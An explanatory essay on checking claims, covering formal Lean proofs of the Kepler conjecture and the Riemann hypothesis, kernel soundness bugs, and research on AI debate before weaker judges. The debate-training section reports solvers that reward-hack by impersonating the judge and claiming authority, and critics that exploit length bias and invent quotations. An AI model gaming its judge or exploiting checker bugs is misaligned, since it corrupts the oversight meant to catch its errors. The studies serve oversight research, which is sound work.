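The proof of the Kepler conjecture was harder to referee. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with help from Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and relied on large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees, who worked on it for years. They reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of it, and the journal's editor told Hales that they had run out of energy. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

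Hales was not satisfied with the referees' 99% certainty, so he started a project to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check. The team finished in 2014. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the project took about 20 work-years and the formal proof is about 500,000 lines long. It confirmed the theorem, as the referees had expected, and mathematicians no longer had to rely on the referees' impression that the proof was correct.

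By 2026 AI had made formal proofs much faster to produce. Hales reports that Anthropic's system produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Here is a very short theorem in Lean, adapted from an example in *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025):

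```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem and, after the colon, states that 2 equals 2. The proof comes after "by" and consists of the command "rfl", short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. If someone changes the statement to 2 = 3, the same proof fails because the two sides are different.

The author can also write "sorry" in place of a proof. Abramov explains that this closes any goal, even a false one, so that people can sketch an argument and fill in the details later. Anyone checking finished work has to make sure no "sorry" remains.

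Longer proofs use commands that search for arguments or do algebra automatically, but these commands must produce a complete proof in Lean's basic language. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks each step of that proof against a fixed set of rules. The check is the same whether the proof comes from a student, a Fields medallist or a language model. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the component that everyone has to trust. Everything outside it can be faulty or even dishonest, because the kernel should reject an invalid step wherever it came from.

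A human referee relies partly on the author's reputation and reads the routine parts of a proof quickly. A proof assistant's kernel checks every step. Formal proofs are so long because the kernel can't fill in missing steps, even ones that any mathematician would consider obvious.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, the function is the sum

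ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to all complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. The positions of those other zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a simple estimate.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with the company's model Claude. The release consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, and included no written proof. The Lean proof also covered the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

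The proof has three main parts, according to *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an online reading guide. The first and hardest shows that a certain sum over primes cannot exceed a given limit across long ranges of numbers. The second shows that a zero with real part greater than ½ would eventually push the sum past that limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function. A zero with real part less than ½ would have a mirror image with real part greater than ½, so all the zeros in question have real part ½.

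No group of referees could have read this. At one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day, it would take a person about 16 years. Occasional slips would also matter more than they do in a short proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations, mostly definitions and smaller theorems. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal mistake, the chance that all of them were sound would be

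(1 − 10⁻⁶)<sup>1,484,729</sup> ≈ 0.23.

Programs checked the proof within a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded the first results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). By that evening all the files had compiled and passed through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes on a large computer, and another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes. Older versions of two checkers could not process one construction in the proof, and a third checker hit its time limit on five files but passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. None of the checkers found an error.

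The next day the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code themselves. Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, finished a separate set of checks the same day and found no errors.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run.

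Another proposed proof of the generalized hypothesis appeared on 20 November and shows how slow the older method is. In *Hurried Announcement*, Ravi Vakil (2026) posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had studied it for months and given extensive feedback, but Vakil could say only that it looked good so far. Vakil asked readers to check it quickly and formalize it. After Conrad's months of work, another person understood the argument, a benefit that no kernel provides.

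### What people still had to check

A kernel can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what mathematicians mean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version replaces "positive whole numbers" with "natural numbers". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

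That mistake would have stopped anyone from proving the statement. The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it can make a hard theorem easy to prove without any warning from Lean.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib. This was more than ten months before Alpöge's release, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the new proof. Experts in number theory and in Lean had also examined it. The formal statement fits on two lines. In words, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The statement excludes 1 because Lean gives every function a value at every input, even at 1, where the zeta function is undefined. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement.

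Most statements are harder to examine. Buzzard describes the AI company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Understanding the statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw the Lean code could easily have assumed so.

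A correct theorem can also come with a faulty written proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match the written proof it accompanied. When an AI system translates an argument into Lean, it can replace a wrong step with one that works. The theorem is then proved, but someone who learns from the paper may learn a bad argument. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing only the code.

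People also have to know what a proof assumes. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, including any remaining "sorry". Both Sutherland and Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the last lets it treat equivalent objects as the same. Mathematicians use these principles routinely.

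The kernel itself can accept an invalid proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that Lean's kernel and the checker nanoda had unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect one expression, and in that position the proof used an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the kernel's, and Lean's developers posted a fix for the kernel an hour after the report.

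Calculations that treat two checkers as independent are valid only if the errors both miss get through by accident. A system that keeps producing proofs until both checkers accept one is searching for those errors. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked, but there would be an incentive to use one to produce a false proof of a famous conjecture.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that extra checkers help much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had passed, and argued instead for kernels with fewer features. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The mistakes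 were found by a deliberate search, not in proofs that anyone had relied on, but they are good evidence that the checkers' errors are not strongly correlated. Paulson's suggestion is compatible with using several checkers, since a simpler kernel is easier to examine.

Lean's developers responded with checkers that come with proofs of their own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. A formal proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, provided the set theory behind the proof is consistent. The software that runs con-leche could still have a bug, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same method.

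Claude therefore helped to write both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers, and Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run their checks. A shared flaw would be a real worry if this were the only evidence, but Lean's own kernel and nanoda also accepted the proof, as did checkers that other people had written in several programming languages. Many people also compiled the code and got an identical exported file.

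The 1979 argument has held up only in part. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had read its proof, which De Millo and colleagues thought would not happen with formal proofs. But they accepted it because other people had spent years examining a two-line statement, the definitions behind it and a few small programs, with the kind of scrutiny that theorems used to need. One careful check of the kernel also applies to every proof the kernel verifies. De Millo's point about specifications has held up better, since people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended.

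### Correct before anyone understood it

When mathematicians read and retell a proof, they look for errors and also learn its ideas. A proof assistant's kernel only checks for errors, and mathematicians still had to learn most of the ideas in the Riemann proof. Alpöge had steered the early work, but Claude then took it into areas that Alpöge knew less well. A written version had passed 250,000 pages, which Alpöge considered useless to readers. Rubinstein's guide for mathematicians, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduced the hypothesis to 13 assumptions stated in more familiar terms but did not prove any of them outright.

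Two months earlier, on 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had raised this concern in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to require a new idea, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn it from a textbook. If a company rushes to announce a solution and then moves on to the next problem, the solution is no longer evidence that anyone has gained an insight, and fewer people may be left to develop the ideas in it.

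Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of this but declined to sign. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who work on problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. Gowers thought the declaration implied that only the first attitude was right. He accepted that people learn from attempting problems, and recalled trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. The attempt failed, but through it he found a pattern in the differences between successive powers that made later lessons much easier to follow.

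In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejected more of the medallists' argument. Mathematicians already use theorems they don't fully understand, and the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups ran to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb. Nguyen sees a formally verified proof as one more result to build on. This is Hardwig's epistemic dependence again, except that the chain of trust ends with a program instead of a person who has understood the evidence. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response, agreed with the medallists that understanding matters most, but pointed out that universities had spent decades rewarding mathematicians for how many papers they published.

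Both sides can be right, since Nguyen's argument explains why people can safely use the Riemann hypothesis now, and the medallists' explains why they may not learn much from knowing that it is true. One possible remedy, which Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof*, is to give academic credit for a "motivated explanation" of a result, comparable to the credit traditionally given for proving it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to put mathematics into formal languages, but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage.

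On 29 November the company Axiom Math extended the new proof's method to a wider family of zeta functions in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026). De Millo and colleagues would have recognised this reuse as part of how people come to trust a theorem, though this proof was trusted before it was reused. The new paper assumes three deep results from earlier publications, and its Lean code checks only that the main theorems follow from them. Confidence in those three results still depends on their authors, referees and readers.

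## Debate between two AI systems before a weaker judge

Most questions outside mathematics, such as whether a research plan has a hidden flaw, can't be written in a formal language for Lean to check. When a user can't evaluate an AI system's answer, another AI system can look for mistakes in it. In a debate, the two systems each try to persuade a less capable judge, either a person or a smaller model.

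*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems whose work people can't assess directly. Its central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The honest debater needs to expose only one contradiction, while a liar has to defend a false statement wherever the opponent attacks it, with replies that all fit the facts.

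"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates this with a simple game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. The honest player says that a spot in it is the cat's green eye. The other player, who has to argue for a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. Each player may reveal one pixel, so once they disagree about the colour at a single point, the honest player can reveal it and win. In informal games, the honest player usually won.

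### How a debate narrows a question

Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims there are 26 prime numbers up to 100. There are 25, but she has counted 91 as a prime. The judge has no time to count them all. Alice has to split her total, and she says 15 of the primes are in the lower half and 11 in the upper half. If 26 is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong, and Bob, her opponent, picks the upper half. Alice splits it again, into six primes from 51 to 75 and five from 76 to 100, and Bob picks the second range. After six splits, only the number 91 is left. The judge works out that 91 = 7 × 13, and Alice loses.

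The judge only had to add small numbers and test one of them. If Alice had said 25, Bob would have found no false part to pick. The method also scales well, since a range of a trillion numbers needs only about 40 splits.

Debates in ordinary language can narrow a question in a similar way. In another of Irving's examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow this one line of argument, rather than listing every advantage of both places, until neither can say anything more that would change the judge's mind.

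Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, to work out how far this could go in principle. Suppose Alice says *x*, Bob replies *y*, and the judge applies a quick procedure *H* to the question *q* and both statements. Alice is certain to win if

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", which lets the same judge settle harder questions. A judge working alone can settle problems in P, roughly those a computer can solve quickly. With one adviser to supply evidence, the judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in games such as Go with a limit on the number of moves. The theorem doesn't cover debaters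 who miss the best argument or judges who misapply *H*.

The paper's one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image and identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Part of that improvement came from requiring the liar to name a digit in advance, which left the judge to choose between two digits instead of ten. When any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar, the honest program won 74.4% of the time.

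Irving and colleagues also worried that people might reject a sound argument if they don't believe its conclusion. Debate is also difficult when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, since refuting one may prove little. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano organised debates between people on physics puzzles, which drew attention to another problem, the obfuscated argument. One debater presents a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate. The opponent can't refute the argument, so the judge may wrongly conclude that it is sound.

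### Consultancy and the early experiments

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

Researchers often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right on 50% of the questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that, under those conditions, judges have done worse with a consultant than with a debate. In consultancies with human judges, many of the mistakes arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can bring back to the judge's attention.

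Assigning sides departs from Irving's original proposal, which let both debaters choose what to argue and even agree. The experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also dropped Irving's rule that judges should vote against any debater caught lying, partly because a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied.

In the first tests on long reading passages, in 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In a 2023 experiment, debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues kept the text hidden and optimised model debaters for persuasiveness. Model judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with about 50% without a debate. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when judges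 could see everything the debaters saw, they were not consistently more accurate with a debate than when they answered the question directly.

In experiments where only the debaters can read the source text, they can help the judge by quoting it, and one well-chosen quotation may settle the question. These experiments therefore resemble fact-checking against a source. If the judge has the same material, the debaters can help only by reasoning about it better than the judge does.

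### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) used tasks of this harder kind. A proposer solved a problem in programming, logic or mathematics. A critic, the same model in another role, decided whether to agree with the solution and gave its reasons. The two then exchanged rebuttals, and a weaker model from the same family decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

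The table gives the judges' macro-F1 scores from the June 2026 version of the study. The F1 score for wrong solutions combines the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected with the share of its rejections that were correct. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for correct solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. If 60% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

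| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
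| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight cases, by 14 to 16 points in four of them and by about 6 points for gpt-oss in mathematics. In plain accuracy, the five gains were smaller, from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

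Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate in mathematics, because all three judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after seeing the solution alone. In the gpt-oss debate, the judge did only about as well as it had with the solution alone. Debate substantially improved the judge's performance over seeing the solution alone in four of eight cases.

A single critique helped the judge about as much as a full debate, and sometimes more. Once the critic had raised an objection, rebuttals rarely added anything useful.

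The critics mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge detected about 39% of wrong solutions in consultancy and 67% after a debate. Its false alarm rate stayed at about 5%.

### Checking an objection or taking it on trust

One of the programming problems gives two numbers, *n* and *s*. The program has to build a tree of *n* nodes. Each node's size is the number of nodes in its branch, including itself, and the sizes have to add up to *s*. If no such tree exists, the program should print "No".

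The proposer's program printed "No" if *s* was less than *n*, but that limit is too low. The node at the top has size *n*, and each of the other *n* − 1 nodes has a size of at least 1, so the smallest possible total is

*n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1.

Without a critic, the judge tried the examples from the problem statement and one other easy case, found no fault and accepted the program. After a debate, the judge tried the input *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program printed "Yes" and a tree whose sizes add up to 5 instead of 3, so the judge rejected it.

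Elasky and colleagues present this as a success for the critic, but their published transcript shows that the judge deserves most of the credit. The critic had endorsed the program and listed *n* = 2 and *s* = 2 among the tests that the program passed, although the only tree with two nodes has a total of 3. Later the critic worked out the correct minimum in its reasoning but kept defending the program, citing an instruction to stand by its position. The judge noticed the faulty test and found a counterexample of its own. A mistaken speech can evidently help a judge who checks it. However, each condition had only one attempt, so the judge might also have found the error on a second try without any debate.

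In another transcript, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic pointed out that the program would fail on 0. The gpt-oss judge then wrote out a table of test results in which the program had a special rule for 0. No such rule existed, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers had Claude Opus label samples of the transcripts to measure how often judges checked solutions themselves. When the gpt-oss judge reached the right verdict on a programming problem, it had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. The judges that gained most from debate did their own checking in at least 78% of such cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge seems to have treated the critic's view as testimony it could summarise instead of testing.

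Even the better judges look less independent in later figures from Elasky and colleagues, who measured recall, the share of cases of a given kind that a judge identifies. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because questions that mislead a critic are harder for everyone. Still, the researchers now suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges "rubber stamping" a critic that spots wrong solutions better than they do.

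Elasky and colleagues' results may depend on the critics' good faith. The critics could agree with a correct solution, and nobody assigned them a false claim to defend. One reader objected that this is closer to helping a grader than to adversarial debate. The team accepted that their debates were not adversarial and said they also wanted to test competitive ones. Their experiment measures how well a weak judge uses advice that is usually honest, and is weaker evidence of how well the judge resists a dishonest critic.

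The benefit also shrinks as the judge improves. When a model as large as the debaters judged the Qwen programming debates, the gain over consultancy fell from 14 points to about 3. The larger judge scored much higher than the smaller one after a consultancy, but about the same after a debate. A critic from the same family may also share the judge's blind spots, and every pair in the study came from one family.

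### Judges who start with a false belief

Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested judges with strong prior beliefs, dividing them into people with mainstream views and sceptics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, but had each participant judge only one debate so that earlier debates couldn't influence the verdict.

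The study used 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One statement in each pair was true. For example, one pair was about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The first statement said that the policy limited an existing market, and the second said that it supported exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never flew will tend to choose the second statement, which is false. About half the participants started with a false belief of this kind. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

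Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, but the main debate result comes from only about 90 of them. The margin of error on the 57.6% is therefore about 10 percentage points, so these judges may have ended up little better than chance. They also started well below chance, so some of the rise could be a return to a more typical score. The evidence that debate moved people towards the truth is fairly good, but about four in ten were still wrong afterwards.

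People who read a debate alone or before a group discussion were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. When the researchers combined participants' answers into group votes and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A dispute about the history of aviation, unlike Wason's card puzzle, may have no argument that settles the matter for everyone.

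Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to model judges. In one version, the judges used knowledge from their training. In another, the researchers' instructions assigned them a general belief that was either true or false.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate, own knowledge | After debate | Accuracy before debate, assigned belief | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
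| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |

Of these changes, the only statistically significant ones were gains for GPT-5.2 using its own knowledge and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with assigned beliefs. A much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% when it used its own knowledge.

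The contrast in the study's title is weaker than it sounds. When models already answer 85–93% of the questions correctly, a debate can raise their accuracy only a little but could lower it a lot. The assigned beliefs remove that initial accuracy, but a model told to hold a false belief may keep it because it is following instructions, a constraint people don't face when they change their minds.

Correlated errors also affected panels of model judges. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 19% and 26%. Carro and colleagues suggest that among identical judges, the majority view wins whether or not it is correct. Larger panels were no more accurate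 than smaller ones.

### Debate as a training method

All these experiments used debate to judge answers from trained models. Irving and colleagues wanted to use it during training, where a judge's mistakes can do more damage.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model writes answers, a judge model scores them, and training adjusts the first model to score higher. If the judge has a weakness, such as a bias toward confident language, training rewards the model for exploiting it, which is called reward hacking. The scores keep rising while the answers get worse, and people may not notice without an answer key.

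In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics questions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the questions itself and did not change during training. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

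In the version without debate, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The share of favourable votes, *r*, was the model's reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short critique of the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 − *r*, so if six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

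Without a critic, the solver soon learned to manipulate the judge. It claimed authority, declared questions flawed and added comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's assessments became shallower and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

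With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between AI feedback and an answer key. The 2-point improvement matters less than its persistence. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so training that stays near its best is much safer to run.

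Part of the delay in reward hacking may simply be due to slower training. The researchers quartered the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model, to keep the debate version stable. Only about half of the examples trained the solver, so it had less opportunity to learn both tricks and mathematics. Slower training is less likely to explain the higher peak or the absence of impersonation late in training.

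### Critics that exploit the judge

In early trials with no length limit, the critics learned to write longer and longer critiques. The judge favoured longer text, so the critics soon won on almost every question. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critics from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably produce critics that exploit the judge.

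Even with the word limits, the critics were not reliably honest. They were instructed to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded them only for defeating the solver. They often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Some of their objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, and others were quibbles about the wording of the question.

The problem got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Critics then invented quotations from the solutions and claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts and raised the solver's accuracy, even though the replies also used capital letters and accusations to persuade. Replies made no difference with the stronger judge, much as Elasky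 and colleagues found. Rebuttals may be worth the extra step mainly when a critic has learned to make false claims that the judge can't detect.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which training by debate improved the solutions, but critics learned to win with spurious objections and exploitation of the judge grew worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results partly to easier questions, most of which Wells's model could solve before training. Wells and colleagues also limited how long the model could reason. The two experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on how the designers balance the game.

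Another experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, bears directly on Irving's claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. They used the answer key to train critics. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the critic had trouble convincing the judge because the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

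The judge's weaknesses were also easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the questions, skill at winning the judge's approval carried over to new questions better than skill at solving them did. This is probably because the same tricks work on the judge whatever the question, while different areas of mathematics require different skills.

Debate did cope with one simple form of dishonesty. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction, because correct solutions were an easier way to win. The solver also learned this without a critic, although its accuracy peaked higher with one. An instruction is a mild test, since a dishonest habit acquired during training might be much harder to remove.

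In mathematics, judges can also rework a disputed step to see who is right, an advantage they would lack in other subjects. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones when a question depends on values or has no agreed answer. Developers most need a judge for these questions because they are least likely to have an answer key for them.

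## What the working checks have in common and where they differ

A judge who can redo a disputed step in a calculation doesn't have to trust either debater. Checkers in several other practices can also check claims without trusting their source, which helps explain why some practices remove errors much better than others. The table compares all eight practices. Its entries on shared errors are the least certain, because few studies measured people and AI systems in the same way.

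| Practice | What the checker has that the author lacks | Can the checker test an objection on the spot? | Do author and checker share errors? | Who pays for an error? | Does the correction last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, alone or with a partner | At most, another memory | Rarely | Often, when the same associations mislead both | Whoever relies on the memory | In a shared list, but not in each person's memory |
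| Repair | Their own understanding of the remark | Yes for meaning, seldom for facts | Little between people; heavily when a model rechecks itself | Both speakers, or the chatbot's user | Usually only for that conversation |
| Group discussion | An argument or insight the others missed | Yes, if the answer is provable | Somewhat among people, heavily among models | The group, or the models' user | Partly for people, who may learn the method |
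| Fact-checking | Documents, records or search results | Yes, if a source settles the point | Little, unless the author supplied the sources | The publication and the author, or the AI's user | Yes, in the published text |
| Citation | The cited work | Yes, but few people try | Little, if the checker reads the source | Mostly readers | Rarely, because few people report or fix errors |
| Peer review | Specialist knowledge, but seldom the data | Sometimes | Somewhat among people, heavily among AI reviewers | Authors and readers, seldom reviewers | Yes, if the authors revise the paper |
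| Formal proof | A program that applies fixed rules | Yes, at every step | Little between separately written checkers | The author, and anyone who builds on the result | Yes, and it carries over to later proofs |
| Debate | A critic's objection, sometimes with a quotation | Sometimes | Probably heavily between models of one family | The judge or user | Only if someone records the verdict or trains on it |

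### What makes a check work

Outside evidence clearly helps. Search made models much more accurate on facts that had changed, whereas GPT-4 became less accurate when it reviewed its own mathematics. But groups solved Wason's card puzzle with no more evidence than the individuals who failed it, because members could see when an explanation was right. A search result and a good argument both let a checker test an objection without taking anyone's word for it. Being asked "Are you sure?" or hearing that a partner remembers something differently gives the checker nothing to test.

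Small objections are easier to test. It takes seconds to confirm that 91 is 7 × 13 or that a program fails on the input 0. However, a small objection settles the matter only if the larger claim depends on the point it refutes. One false step invalidates a proof, but a medical conclusion may survive the loss of one weak study if ten good ones support it. Peer reviewers often disagree about whether a paper is important, and no single test can settle that question.

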